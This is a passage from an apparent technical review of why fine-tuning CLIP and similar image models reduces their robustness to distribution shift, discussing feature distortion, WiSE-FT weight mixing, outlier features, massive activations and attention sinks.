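*The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* (Andreassen et al., 2021) measured effective robustness (ER) after every epoch of fine-tuning instead of only at the end. Most of the models were Big Transfer (BiT) networks, which are large ResNets trained on labels rather than captions. The best had been trained on JFT, Google's private dataset of 300 million images.

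During fine-tuning on ImageNet, the effective robustness of these pretrained models on ImageNet-V2 rose, peaked partway through training and then disappeared. Networks that started from random weights never had significant effective robustness. Larger networks and larger pretraining sets gave higher peaks.

Accuracy on ImageNet-V2 kept rising while ER fell, but more slowly than the trend for ordinary ImageNet models predicts. ER can therefore fall even when a model isn't getting worse on shifted images.

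How much ER a model kept after fine-tuning also depended on the shift. The BiT model that lost all its ER on ImageNet-V2 kept some on ImageNet-R and ObjectNet. CLIP shows a similar contrast. Zero-shot CLIP scores 76.2% on ImageNet and 70.1% on ImageNet-V2, where the trend that Andreassen and colleagues fitted predicts 64.2%. A linear probe on the same encoder scores 75.9% on ImageNet-V2, and the trend predicts 75.8%, so its ER on this test set is close to zero. Over all five shifts, the probe still has an ER of 25 points.

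Andreassen and colleagues found that effective robustness changed in the same way during fine-tuning whether they trained the whole network or only its last layer. BiT can therefore lose effective robustness while its encoder stays the same, as can CLIP with a linear probe.

Andreassen and colleagues also compared which images the models classify correctly. For each pair of models, they measured the share of images that the less accurate model gets right and the more accurate one gets wrong. This share is low for ordinary ImageNet models, which mostly misclassify the same images, but it was unusually high for BiT at its ER peak and for zero-shot CLIP. Every standard model in the comparison misclassified the same 4.8% of ImageNet's test images, but the best BiT model classified a tenth of these correctly. Andreassen and colleagues looked through all 237 images that BiT got right in this group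 and found no pattern.

By the end of fine-tuning, BiT's predictions again resembled those of ordinary models. CLIP's predictions remained more unusual, even though it had almost no effective robustness on ImageNet-V2. Unusual predictions are therefore not enough to make a model robust.

Fine-tuning may reduce robustness because the model forgets what it learned in pretraining. To test this, Andreassen and colleagues fine-tuned an ImageNet-trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, and its ImageNet accuracy fell from 69% to 39%. Mixing ImageNet pictures into the fine-tuning data kept that accuracy at 63% but preserved no more effective robustness (ER). This was a small model on a small dataset, but the result suggests that staying accurate on the pretraining task isn't enough to preserve robustness.

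### How a random classifier layer distorts features

*Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar et al., 2022) explains how fine-tuning can damage a good encoder. Standard fine-tuning adds a linear layer with random weights, called the head, on top of the encoder and trains both together. While the head is still inaccurate, its errors also change the encoder. The features of images similar to the training images change more than those of other images. The head learns to work with the changed features, so it does badly on images whose features have changed less.

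Their proof uses a simplified model that predicts a number from an input $x$ as $v^\top B x$. The matrix $B$ is the encoder, which turns the input into a few features, and $v$ is the head. If the rows of $X$ are the training inputs and $Y$ holds the correct outputs, the loss is $L = \lVert XB^\top v - Y\rVert^2$, and its gradient with respect to the encoder is

$$\nabla_B L = 2\,v\,(XB^\top v - Y)^\top X .$$

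If a direction $u$ is perpendicular to every training input, then $Xu = 0$ and the gradient multiplied by $u$ is also zero. Fine-tuning therefore never changes $Bu$, the encoder's output for $u$, although it does change the encoder's outputs for the training inputs.

Kumar and colleagues illustrate the consequence with two-dimensional inputs. The following version uses made-up numbers.

1. The correct output is $2x_1 + 2x_2$. The pretrained encoder computes one feature, $x_1 + x_2$, so $B = (1, 1)$ and the ideal head is $v = 2$.
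2. Every training input lies along the first axis, for example $(1, 0)$ with the correct output 2. A linear probe keeps $B$ fixed, learns $v = 2$ and is then right for all inputs.
3. Fine-tuning starts from $v = 0$ and changes $v$ and the first entry of $B$ together. If the steps are very small, the squares of these two numbers grow by equal amounts. Training stops when their product is 2, which happens at about $v = 1.25$ and $B = (1.60, 1)$.
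4. The fine-tuned model correctly predicts 2 for $(1, 0)$. For $(0, 1)$ it predicts 1.25, although the correct output is also 2.

Stopping early would not help, because $v$ is even smaller before training ends. But if the head trains alone first, it reaches $v = 2$ and the training error is already zero when fine-tuning begins, so the encoder doesn't change.

For the general case, Kumar and colleagues prove a lower bound on the mean squared error $L_{\text{ood}}$ on shifted data, which holds at every time $t$ during fine-tuning:

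$$\sqrt{L_{\text{ood}}(t)} \;\ge\; \sqrt{\sigma_{\min}(\Sigma)}\left(\frac{\cos\theta}{\sqrt{k}}\cdot\frac{\min\big(\varphi,\ \varphi^2/\lVert w_\star\rVert\big)}{\big(1+\lVert w_\star\rVert\big)^2}-\epsilon\right).$$

The most important term is $\varphi$, which measures how poorly the initial head $v_0$ matches the ideal head $v_\star$, with $\varphi^2 = |(v_0^\top v_\star)^2 - (v_\star^\top v_\star)^2|$. There are $k$ pretrained features, and their error is $\epsilon$. The vector $w_\star$ contains the coefficients of the correct function. The value of $\cos\theta$ is positive if every direction the encoder uses lies at least partly outside the space of the training inputs. The term $\sigma_{\min}(\Sigma)$ is the mean squared size of the shifted data along the direction where it is smallest.

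With perfect features and a poor initial head, the bound is positive, so fine-tuning always leaves some error on shifted data, while a linear probe on the same features leaves none. In the proof, the head must come close to the ideal head $v_\star$ to predict correctly on inputs outside the training space. But fine-tuning changes the head and encoder together, so by the time the head has moved that far, the encoder's features for training-like inputs have changed too much for $v_\star$ to fit them.

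### Training the head first

Kumar and colleagues tested this on ten distribution shifts, including four of the five main ones. On ImageNet, they used CLIP's ViT-B/16. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Training on ImageNet labels | ImageNet | V2 | R | Sketch | A | Average of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head only (linear probe) | 79.7 | 69.7 | 70.6 | 46.4 | 45.7 | 58.1 |
| Whole network | 81.7 | 71.5 | 52.4 | 40.5 | 27.8 | 48.1 |

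Full fine-tuning was 2 points better on ImageNet and ImageNet-V2, but 18 points worse on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A. Training the head first and then the whole network, with the same amount of computation, also gave 81.7% on ImageNet and averaged about 60.6% on the four shifts (calculated from the published averages). Because both methods have the same ImageNet accuracy, the difference of more than 12 points on the shifts is a difference in robustness.

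Ordinary fine-tuning averaged 61.3% accuracy over all ten shifts, compared with 67.1% for the linear probe. This was even with the stopping point and learning rate for fine-tuning chosen by accuracy on the shifted data, which nobody could do in practice.

Measurements of the features support the theory less clearly. On Living-17, a dataset of animals whose test images show different subtypes from the training images, Kumar and colleagues measured how far fine-tuning moved each image's activation vector. The average distance was 0.0188 for images like the training data and 0.0167 for shifted ones. As the theory predicts, the features of shifted images moved less, but they still moved 89% as far, whereas in the simplified model some features don't move at all. Training the head first made a much larger difference, reducing the distances to 0.0011 and 0.0009.

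Linear probing, which keeps the encoder fixed, is not always more robust than full fine-tuning. When Kumar and colleagues used a weaker pretrained encoder on Living-17, full fine-tuning did better on the shifted images (71% against 66%). *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) compares seven fine-tuning strategies over six training domains and reports the lowest out-of-distribution robustness for linear probing (61%) and the highest for full fine-tuning (73%). Weaker features or smaller shifts might explain this.

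A randomly initialized head also can't be the only reason CLIP loses robustness, because models that start from CLIP's zero-shot head, which is made from class names, still lose robustness during fine-tuning. This is compatible with the theory if the zero-shot head is good but not ideal. Training only the head raises the ImageNet accuracy of CLIP's largest model from 76.6% to 85.2%, so the head has plenty of room to improve, and full fine-tuning achieves some of that improvement by changing the encoder.

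### Mixing the two sets of weights

Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, found a simple way to recover much of the lost accuracy. Their method, WiSE-FT, fine-tunes a zero-shot model as usual, starting from the zero-shot head, and then averages the old and new weights. If $\theta_0$ is the list of all the zero-shot model's weights and $\theta_1$ is the corresponding list after fine-tuning, the mixed model has the weights

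$$\theta_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta_1 ,$$

where the mixing weight $\alpha$ runs from 0 (zero-shot) to 1 (fully fine-tuned). Trying another value of $\alpha$ requires no further training.

If fine-tuning changes only the classifier matrix $W$, mixing weights is the same as mixing class scores, because

$$\big((1-\alpha)W_0 + \alpha W_1\big)h = (1-\alpha)\,W_0h + \alpha\,W_1h .$$

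In this case, Wortsman and colleagues found that the mixture works because the two classifiers make different mistakes, and each tends to have a larger gap between its top two scores on the kind of data where it is more accurate. When the two disagree, the mixture's prediction therefore matches the zero-shot classifier's more often on most shifts, and the fine-tuned classifier's more often on ImageNet.

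The equation doesn't hold for a whole network, and averaging the weights of two networks trained from different random starts typically gives accuracy no better than chance. Averaging presumably works here because fine-tuning begins at $\theta_0$ and stays in a region where the weights in between also give good models. The table shows accuracies in percent for CLIP's ViT-L/14 at a higher image resolution, along with ER values calculated from the formula for the five-shift average.

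| $\alpha$ | ImageNet | Average of five | ER, in points | V2 | R | Sketch | ObjectNet | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76.6 | 73.3 | 38 | 70.5 | 89.0 | 60.9 | 68.5 | 77.6 |
| 0.25 | 84.2 | 77.1 | 33 | 77.5 | 90.3 | 64.6 | 72.1 | 81.0 |
| 0.4 | 86.2 | 77.3 | 30 | 79.2 | 89.9 | 65.0 | 71.9 | 80.7 |
| 0.5 | 86.8 | 76.9 | 28 | 79.5 | 89.4 | 64.7 | 71.1 | 79.9 |
| 0.75 | 87.0 | 74.1 | 25 | 78.8 | 86.1 | 62.5 | 68.1 | 75.2 |
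| 1 | 86.2 | 68.6 | 21 | 76.8 | 79.8 | 57.9 | 63.3 | 65.4 |

ER falls along the whole path, but for different reasons before and after $\alpha = 0.4$. Up to that point, accuracy on the shifts rises by 4 points, and ER falls only because ImageNet accuracy rises by almost 10. After it, ImageNet accuracy hardly changes, while accuracy on the shifts falls by nearly 9 points. The models at $\alpha = 0.4$ and $\alpha = 1$ both score 86.2% on ImageNet, but the model at $\alpha = 1$ is 15 points worse on ImageNet-A and 10 points worse on ImageNet-R.

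These two models are about the closest thing to a controlled comparison in this literature. They have the same architecture and ImageNet accuracy, and learned from the same data. If a measure of the representation explains robustness, it should differ clearly between them.

Wortsman and colleagues also found that a fine-tuned model's ImageNet accuracy is a poor indicator of how much robustness it has lost. They fine-tuned CLIP's ViT-B/16 with learning rates (which set the size of each training step) of $3\cdot10^{-5}$ and $3\cdot10^{-6}$. After ten passes over the data, the two models' accuracy differed by 0.3 points on ImageNet but by up to 8 points under distribution shift. Penalising the distance from the zero-shot weights during training did no better than mixing the zero-shot and fine-tuned weights afterwards.

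The method can also work for models trained without text. Compared with the fine-tuned model, mixing with $\alpha = 0.8$ raised the accuracy of a vision transformer pretrained on JFT's labels by 2.2 points on the shifts and kept its ImageNet accuracy within 0.2 points.

### Kurtosis and concept count along the path

Crabbé and colleagues used the same mixing method to create a series of models between each zero-shot CLIP model and its fine-tuned version. For each one, they measured ER, the concept count and kurtosis, which they calculated on both ImageNet and the shifted images.

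For the models pretrained on OpenAI's data or LAION, ER, kurtosis and concept count all declined gradually as $\alpha$ rose from 0 to 1. For those pretrained on YFCC-15M and CC-12M, accuracy rose steadily on both ImageNet and the shifted datasets, while ER peaked at $\alpha = 0.4$ and then fell. Kurtosis and concept count began to drop substantially only after that point. Crabbé and colleagues conclude that these two measures are good proxies for tracking a model's ER.

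The agreement on the OpenAI and LAION paths is weak evidence for a direct link. Any two quantities that decline steadily along a path have a rank correlation of 1, whatever causes each decline. The share of the zero-shot weights in the mixture, $1-\alpha$, would track ER equally well, and so would many other statistics that differ between the two ends of the path.

A correlation with ER along these fine-tuning paths can be misleading. The concept count, for example, follows ER along them but not across separately trained models. Fine-tuning evidently lowers both the concept count and ER, and the decline in kurtosis could likewise be an effect of fine-tuning. The ImageNet-Captions control, which has no outlier features, remains the better evidence for kurtosis.

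The YFCC and CC-12M paths are more informative because ER rises along them before it falls. They show that kurtosis and ER can start to fall at about the same point. But Crabbé and colleagues don't describe an earlier rise in kurtosis to match the one in ER, and the rise in ER may come partly from how ER is calculated. The zero-shot ResNet-50 trained on YFCC-15M scores 32% on ImageNet, and the trend predicts that a model with that score will get 11% on the shifts. Even if the model lost no accuracy under the shifts, its ER would be only 21 points. Mixing in the fine-tuned weights makes such a weak model more accurate, which gives its ER more room to grow.

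Crabbé and colleagues also fine-tuned the models at the end of all these paths in the same way, for ten passes with a learning rate of $3\cdot10^{-5}$. Wortsman and colleagues found that this setting gives low robustness. A useful test would be to measure kurtosis after fine-tuning at the lower rate of $3\cdot10^{-6}$. If outlier features are closely linked to robustness, they should survive better in the model that does better on the shifts. If training on labels removes them regardless of robustness, kurtosis should be close to 3 at both rates.

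### Which layers change

To find where fine-tuning changes the network, Crabbé and colleagues compared each layer of a zero-shot model with the same layer of its fine-tuned version. They measured similarity with centered kernel alignment (CKA) on both ImageNet and distribution-shifted images. Across encoders and pretraining sets, similarity often dropped sharply at the last layer.

This supports their decision to look for signs of robustness at the last layer, but it doesn't show that the change there causes the loss. The last layer of a zero-shot CLIP model has to produce vectors that match those of the text encoder. Fine-tuning on labels removes that requirement, so the layer might change a great deal even if robustness stayed the same.

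The drop in CKA must also reflect a change in how the layer arranges images relative to one another, not just the loss of outlier features. CKA subtracts each coordinate's average over the images before comparing the layers, so removing a large value that is the same for every image wouldn't lower it. Most of CLIP's large coordinates seem to have such constant values.

Some of the robustness is lost by training a new classifier, even when the encoder stays fixed. Wortsman and colleagues trained a new classifier on the fixed encoder and, in a separate run, trained the whole network, so we can separate the effect of the classifier from that of changing the encoder for the ViT-L/14.

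| Training on ImageNet labels | ImageNet | Average of five shifts | ER, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (zero-shot) | 76.6 | 73.4 | 38 |
| Classifier only | 85.2 | 72.6 | 27 |
| Whole network | 86.2 | 68.6 | 21 |

Full fine-tuning lowers effective robustness (ER) by 17 points. Training only the classifier accounts for about 11 of these, although it leaves every activation vector unchanged. Compared with training only the classifier, training the encoder as well lowers accuracy on the shifted datasets by 4 points and raises ImageNet accuracy by only 1. Changes in the activation vectors, including lower kurtosis, could therefore explain only the remaining loss of about 6 points of ER.

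The best evidence that changes in the encoder matter comes from training the head before fine-tuning the whole model. On Living-17, this moved the activation vectors far less than ordinary fine-tuning did, and Kumar and colleagues found that it raised accuracy on the shifted images from 77.8% to 82.6%. But it limits the movement of the whole vector, so it can't show which features are responsible. A more specific experiment would fine-tune one model with only the outlier coordinates held at their zero-shot values, and a second with only the other coordinates held. If outlier features matter in themselves, the first model should keep more of its accuracy on the shifts than the second.

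## Where very large activations come from and whether they cause robustness

Fine-tuning a CLIP model on ImageNet's labels removes its outlier features and lowers its robustness, but this doesn't show whether the outlier features helped make the model robust. Knowing how they arise would narrow down the possible explanations. Research on their origins covers very large values in several parts of a network, and a finding about one part may not hold for another.

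### Outlier features, massive activations and high-norm patches

A vision transformer turns each patch of an image into a vector, called a token, and adds an extra one, the CLS token, to collect information about the whole image. The tokens pass through a series of blocks. In each block, the tokens exchange information in an attention step, and a small network called an MLP (multilayer perceptron) processes each token separately. Both steps add their results to the token instead of replacing it, so a large value that appears in an early block can persist through the later ones. At the end, CLIP's vision transformers multiply the CLS token by a matrix to produce the activation vector.

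Outlier features are unusually large coordinates of that final vector, where Crabbé and colleagues measured them. Massive activations are individual values in the hidden layers that are orders of magnitude larger than the rest. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) studied them in language models and vision transformers, and *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues, 2026) looked for them in small networks as well. High-norm patches are patch tokens whose whole vector is unusually long. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (Jiang, Dravid and colleagues, 2025) traced how they form.

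| Large value | Where it occurs | Measured by | Image models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier feature | A coordinate of the encoder's output | Crabbé and colleagues | CLIP and CoCa |
| Massive activation | A coordinate of a hidden-layer vector | Sun and colleagues | CLIP, DINOv2, masked autoencoder |
| Massive activation | A coordinate of a hidden-layer vector | Fahradyan and colleagues | Small supervised networks |
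| High-norm patch | The whole vector of one patch in a hidden layer | Jiang and colleagues | OpenCLIP, DINOv2 |

Massive activations and high-norm patches are closely related, because a few massive values are enough to give a patch's vector a high norm. Jiang and colleagues found that the neurons behind high-norm patches in an OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 write mainly to a few coordinates, such as 408 and 579.

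The connection to outlier features is less direct. CLIP's output comes from the CLS token, and high-norm patches are separate tokens. The final matrix also mixes the coordinates, so a large value in coordinate 408 of the CLS token doesn't become coordinate 408 of the output. CLIP's ResNets also have outlier features, although they have no series of transformer blocks in which high-norm patches could form.

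### Large and varied training data

Crabbé and colleagues suggest that training on data much larger and more diverse than ImageNet causes both outlier features and robustness. Nearly all their models with outlier features had been trained on such data, and they cite Sun and colleagues, who report similar results for massive activations. In the simplest form of this hypothesis, outlier features are a side effect of the training, so removing them from a trained model would leave its robustness intact.

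Sun and colleagues found massive activations in the large vision transformers of CLIP and DINOv2, but not in that of a masked autoencoder, which learns by filling in hidden parts of images. CLIP and DINOv2 were trained on hundreds of millions of images, while the masked autoencoder was trained only on ImageNet. DINOv2 learns without captions, so massive activations can arise without training on captions.

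Three models are too few to separate the effect of the data from that of the training task. The masked autoencoder also has large values, but they are in a coordinate, number 927, that is large in every token, whereas the massive activations in the other two models occur only in particular tokens. Kurtosis is meant to detect a coordinate that is far larger than the others in every token, so by that standard a network trained on ImageNet alone may have an outlier feature in its hidden layers.

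The amount of data doesn't predict the size of the outliers well. Crabbé and colleagues say the training sets of their robust models are typically several orders of magnitude larger than ImageNet, but CC-12M and YFCC-15M are only about ten times its size. Going from LAION-400M to LAION-2B, about five times the data, raised kurtosis for one CLIP encoder and lowered it for another. Diversity might matter more than size, but none of these studies measured it separately.

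Fahradyan and colleagues found massive activations in small networks trained from scratch, which is the clearest evidence that such activations don't require large, diverse training data. The networks included a simple one for MNIST's handwritten digits, a ResNet-18 and a ViT-Tiny for CIFAR-10, and a ViT-Small for Imagenette, which has only ten ImageNet classes. The largest activations were about 15,000 in the ResNet-18 and 2,000 in the ViT-Small.

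The very large activations that Fahradyan and colleagues found may not be quite the same phenomenon as the massive activations in large models, which are nearly the same for every input. In the MNIST network, the positions of the very large activations depend on the digit, so they carry information about the class. The ViT-Small has them in the CLS token, not in background patches. Fahradyan and colleagues also trained their networks in an unusual way. They left batch normalisation out of the ResNet-18, mostly used no weight decay (a penalty on large weights), and often continued long after test accuracy had levelled off.

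Massive activations can therefore arise without large or diverse data. A weaker version of the common-cause hypothesis is that, with ordinary training, web-scale data may still make outlier features in the final layer more likely. Fahradyan and colleagues didn't test this version, because they tracked the sum of the three largest hidden values instead of the kurtosis of the output.

### The optimiser and the normalisation layers

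Another explanation concerns how training updates the weights. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) investigated why some coordinates of the token representations in language models stand out. In theory, no coordinate should have a special role, because one could rotate all the representations and adjust the weights to match without changing what the model computes. They ruled out layer normalisation and rounding errors as the cause, and tentatively attributed the effect to the Adam optimiser.

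Ordinary gradient descent (SGD) changes the weights $\theta$ in proportion to the gradient $g$, while Adam adjusts the size of the step for each weight separately:

$$\text{SGD: } \theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\, g, \qquad \text{Adam: } \theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}+\epsilon}.$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $m$ is a running average of the gradient, $v$ is a running average of its square, and $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. On the first step, after a standard correction, $m$ equals the gradient $g$ and $\sqrt{v}$ equals $|g|$, so Adam moves every weight by about the same amount. For example, if there are two weights and the gradient is (3, 0.1), Adam moves both by about the same amount.

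1. SGD moves the weights in proportion to (3, 0.1). Adam moves them in proportion to (1, 1).
2. Now rotate the coordinates by 45 degrees. The same gradient becomes about (2.05, 2.19), and Adam again moves in proportion to (1, 1).
3. Undoing the rotation turns Adam's step into about (1.41, 0). SGD's step would still be (3, 0.1).

The two Adam steps differ even though the rotation changed neither the function nor the data. *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer* makes the same point about whole networks. Rotating a network's parameters before training and undoing the rotation afterward changes the final model if it is trained with Adam, but not if it is trained with SGD.

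*From Attention to Activation* tested this explanation on GPT2-style language models with 130 million parameters. It also introduced OrthoAdam, a version of Adam that applies a fixed random rotation to the gradient, calculates the step and rotates it back. The table shows the kurtosis of the hidden layers and the perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text.

| Optimiser | Learned scale in the normalisation layers | Attention | Kurtosis | Perplexity |
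|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | One for all coordinates | Modified | 140.0 | 26.6 |
| RMSProp | One for all coordinates | Modified | 70.5 | 27.4 |
| SGD with momentum | One for all coordinates | Modified | 5.0 | 25.3 |
| SGD without momentum | One for all coordinates | Modified | 3.2 | 33.4 |
| OrthoAdam | One for all coordinates | Modified | 3.0 | 26.8 |
| OrthoAdam | One per coordinate | Modified | 380.9 | 26.7 |
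| OrthoAdam | One for all coordinates | Standard | 323.0 | 27.3 |

Replacing Adam with OrthoAdam removed the outliers and left perplexity almost unchanged, so a language model can perform about as well without them. (The SGD models trained eight times longer than the others, so their perplexities aren't directly comparable.) But changing the optimiser alone wasn't enough. Kurtosis stayed high when the normalisation layers learned a separate scale for each coordinate, which also singles out individual coordinates. It also stayed high with standard attention, and in a related run most of the outliers that remained with standard attention were on the first token of the text.

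Standard attention can encourage large values because its weights always add up to 1, so a token must distribute all its attention even when no token holds useful information for it. Suppose ten irrelevant tokens each get a score of 0 and another token gets a score of 5. Attention weights are proportional to $e^{\text{score}}$, so the other token receives $e^5/(e^5+10)$, or 94%, of the attention. Researchers call such a token an attention sink, and a massive activation is one way to produce its high score. The modified attention adds 1 to the denominator, so the weights can add up to less than 1 and no sink is needed.

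He and colleagues had tried a different remedy in language models. According to *From Attention to Activation*, they removed normalisation layers and greatly reduced what each block adds to the tokens.

The optimiser account explains why a large component would line up with a coordinate, but it explains less well why an image encoder should have a large component in any direction. The account fits the small networks of Fahradyan and colleagues, who trained them all with Adam. But Adam can't be sufficient to produce outlier features in image encoders, because fine-tuning CLIP with an optimiser of this kind removes them. The data, the training task and the optimiser could all play a part.

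### Memory or a constant bias

High-norm patches have a separate explanation, which comes from Darcet and colleagues (2024). According to Jiang and colleagues, Darcet and colleagues found these patches mostly in uniform areas such as plain backgrounds. The patches had lost local detail but contained information about the whole image. Darcet and colleagues concluded that the network uses uninformative patches as memory, much as a processor uses registers, and proposed training vision transformers with extra blank tokens, also called registers, to serve as that memory instead. In the largest DINOv2 model with such registers, Sun and colleagues found massive activations in only one register and in none of the patches.

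Jiang and colleagues found a way to control where high-norm patches appear without retraining. They worked mainly with an OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 trained on LAION-2B.

1. They ran 1,000 ImageNet images through the encoder and found that some patch norms jump after the MLP in layer 6. Strong attention to those patches follows.
2. They looked for neurons in the layers up to that point with high average activations on the high-norm patches, and selected the top ten as "register neurons".
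3. To move the large norms, they copied each of these neurons' highest activation to a token of their choice and set the neuron to zero everywhere else.

The large norms then appeared in the chosen token. Applying the same procedure to randomly chosen neurons did not produce large norms there, even when Jiang and colleagues gave those neurons the register neurons' high activations. Moving the norms to an added blank token left zero-shot ImageNet accuracy unchanged, at 71.3% for the ViT-B/16 and 76.4% for a ViT-L/14, so CLIP's accuracy evidently doesn't depend on the large norms being on an image patch.

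High-norm tokens contain information about the whole image. In DINOv2, a linear classifier given only a high-norm patch scored 84.5% on ImageNet, compared with 85.6% for one given the CLS token and 73.3% for one given a patch from the centre of the image.

But CLIP may not use this information to classify images. When Jiang and colleagues set the register neurons to zero everywhere, the ViT-B/16's accuracy fell from 71.3% to 55.6%. They then added a constant to each attention step in place of the missing token:

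$$\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q\,[K^\top\;\; k']}{\sqrt{d}}\right)\begin{bmatrix}V\\ v'^\top\end{bmatrix}.$$

The matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$ contain the queries, keys and values that each attention step computes from the tokens, and $d$ is the length of each query, key and value. Queries and keys determine how much attention each token gets, and values are what each token contributes. The added $k'$ and $v'$ are averages of the register token's key and value over 1,000 images. With $k'$ and $v'$ added, accuracy returned to 71.3%.

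Since $k'$ and $v'$ are the same for every image, they carry no information about any particular image. The classifier apparently depends on the constant effect of the large values on attention, not on any memory stored with them. Sun and colleagues reached the same conclusion from an intervention on CLIP's ViT-L, and described its massive activations as fixed but crucial biases. They also found that setting massive activations to zero in language models does serious damage, while setting them to their average over many inputs changes very little.

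*Activation Quantization of Vision Encoders Needs Prefixing Registers* supports this view with measurements on a SigLIP ViT-B/16. Inside the MLP, the vectors for outlier tokens had an average cosine similarity of 0.89 between different images, compared with 0.26 for normal tokens. When the backgrounds of some images were blacked out, which makes patches without content easier to identify, the outliers appeared in earlier layers and were larger. This fits the idea that the network has to find uninformative patches before it can use them as sinks.

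A nearly constant value could still affect robustness if attention works less well without it and sketches suffer more than photographs.

Jiang and colleagues showed that moving the large norms can protect CLIP from one kind of error. They took about 1,000 photographs with misleading words written on the objects and moved the norms to the patches with the writing. The words then misled OpenAI's CLIP in 7.5% of cases instead of 50.5%. Covering the writing in the image worked about as well (7.6%), so the intervention probably just erases the content of those patches. It also requires finding the writing first, which Jiang and colleagues did with text-recognition software.

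### Outlier features and the modality gap

Schrodi and colleagues found that a few coordinates account for most of the modality gap between CLIP's image and text vectors. These could be the same coordinates that Crabbé and colleagues call outlier features. Both groups studied OpenAI's ViT-B/16.

A rough calculation suggests some overlap between the large activations and the distance separating images from texts. A single coordinate large enough to cause this model's kurtosis of 81 would have a value of about 0.6 in a unit-length vector. If that coordinate were large for every image and close to zero for texts, it alone would separate the average image from the average text by about 0.6. In the web-trained models that Schrodi and colleagues compared on ImageNet, the total distance was 0.81 to 0.96.

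The two sets of coordinates are unlikely to match exactly. For example, a coordinate that is equally large for images and texts would be an outlier feature but wouldn't contribute to the gap, while one that is large only for texts would contribute to the gap but wouldn't raise the kurtosis of image vectors. The developers of the ANSEL robot found separate pairs of large text and image coordinates. Both pairs probably contribute to the gap, but only the image pair could be outlier features in Crabbé and colleagues' sense. An easy way to check the overlap would be to rank one model's coordinates by both measures and compare the lists.

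If the sets do overlap, the explanation for the modality gap might also apply to outlier features. Schrodi and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to what they call information imbalance. A caption mentions only a small part of what an image shows, and the image encoder has no information about which part. They varied how much the captions revealed, first with synthetic images of digits and then with CC-12M, and found that the imbalance causes the gap. The gap developed even when training started without one.

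This explanation doesn't carry over easily to outlier features. ImageNet-Captions CLIP has none, even though its captions also leave out most of the image. Information imbalance may be necessary for outlier features in CLIP, but it doesn't seem to be enough.

The modality gap is another case where a common cause can make a correlation misleading. Across 98 models, Schrodi and colleagues found that a larger gap went with slightly better performance. But model size and other factors were more strongly related to performance, and after controlling for them, a smaller gap seemed to be better. The association between outlier features and robustness could likewise change if a comparison controlled for the training data.

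### Distance from a network's boundaries

Fahradyan and colleagues make the most detailed case that massive activations affect robustness. They mean robustness to adversarial attacks, not to natural shifts.

Their argument concerns networks with ReLU neurons. Such a neuron computes $w^\top x + b$ from its input $x$ and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. The inputs for which the result is exactly zero form a flat boundary. As long as an input crosses no boundary, the network's output changes linearly with it. The distance from an input to a neuron's boundary is

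$$\text{dist}(x) = \frac{|w^\top x + b|}{\lVert w\rVert}.$$

For a neuron with weights (0.2, 1, −1) and $b = 0$, the input (1, 1, 1.1) is at a distance of 0.1/1.43, or 0.07, from the boundary, so a small change can switch the neuron off. Raising only the first coordinate from 1 to 100 increases the distance to 13.9.

Fahradyan and colleagues turn this into a guarantee for a whole layer. Let $x_k$ be the massive activation, $x_{-k}$ the input with that coordinate set to zero, and $\eta$ a number between 0 and 1. They assume that

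$$\lVert x_{-k}\rVert < \eta\,|x_k| \qquad\text{and}\qquad |w_{i,k}| > \eta\,\lVert w_{i,-k}\rVert \;\text{ for every neuron } i.$$

The massive activation must be larger than the rest of the input taken together, and every neuron must give it enough weight. The input is then more than a distance $\delta$ from every boundary whenever

$$|x_k| > \max_i \frac{\delta\lVert w_i\rVert + |b_i|}{|w_{i,k}| - \eta\lVert w_{i,-k}\rVert}.$$

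The condition is hard to meet for every neuron. If a neuron's weight on the massive activation is zero, increasing the activation doesn't move the input away from that neuron's boundary. In a layer of 200 neurons with random Gaussian weights and 200 inputs, $x_k$ would typically have to be over 2,000 times as large as the rest of the input to meet the condition for the neuron with the smallest weight on $x_k$. Trained weights aren't random, so the real requirement could be much lower or higher.

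In a network with several layers, the required distance in layer $\ell$ grows by a factor of $(1+\alpha)^{\ell-1}$, where $\alpha$ is the largest factor by which any layer's weights can stretch a vector. If $\alpha = 1$, the factor reaches 2,048 in the twelfth layer.

The proof covers only fully connected networks with ReLU neurons and residual connections. Fahradyan and colleagues acknowledge that it leaves out attention and normalisation. Normalisation rescales each token before the MLP, so even an enormous activation can't move the rescaled token arbitrarily far from a boundary. But when one activation is enormous, normalisation shrinks the token's other coordinates, along with any small changes to them, which might have a similar effect in a different way.

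Distance from the boundaries also doesn't guarantee robustness. A purely linear classifier has no such boundaries, yet small changes to an image can easily fool it if its output changes steeply. Fahradyan and colleagues accordingly claim that massive activations cause greater distance from the boundaries, but mostly describe adversarial robustness as co-occurring with them. In their networks, massive activations grew during training as the number of boundaries near the data fell and adversarial accuracy rose.

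They then set the largest activations to zero in trained networks. Because this lowered ordinary accuracy, they measured consistency, the share of predictions that stay the same under attack, whether correct or not. They also measured local complexity, the number of neuron boundaries that pass through a small neighbourhood of the input. GPT here is a small language model trained on Shakespeare, and Pythia 160M is a language model trained on a large text collection.

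| Model | Activations set to zero | Accuracy | Consistency | Local complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Tiny | None | 71.88% | 39.84% | 47.55 |
| ViT-Tiny | 4 largest | 59.38% | 21.88% | 61.97 |
| ViT-Tiny | 4 random | 71.72% | 38.75% | 47.20 |
| GPT | None | 63.48% | 59.38% | 11.65 |
| GPT | 4 largest | 25.98% | 1.95% | 43.09 |
| GPT | 4 random | 63.67% | 57.30% | 11.62 |
| Pythia 160M | None | 41.21% | 6.64% | 2,483 |
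| Pythia 160M | 6 largest | 21.09% | 0.98% | 3,256 |
| Pythia 160M | 6 random | 40.55% | 6.05% | 2,518 |

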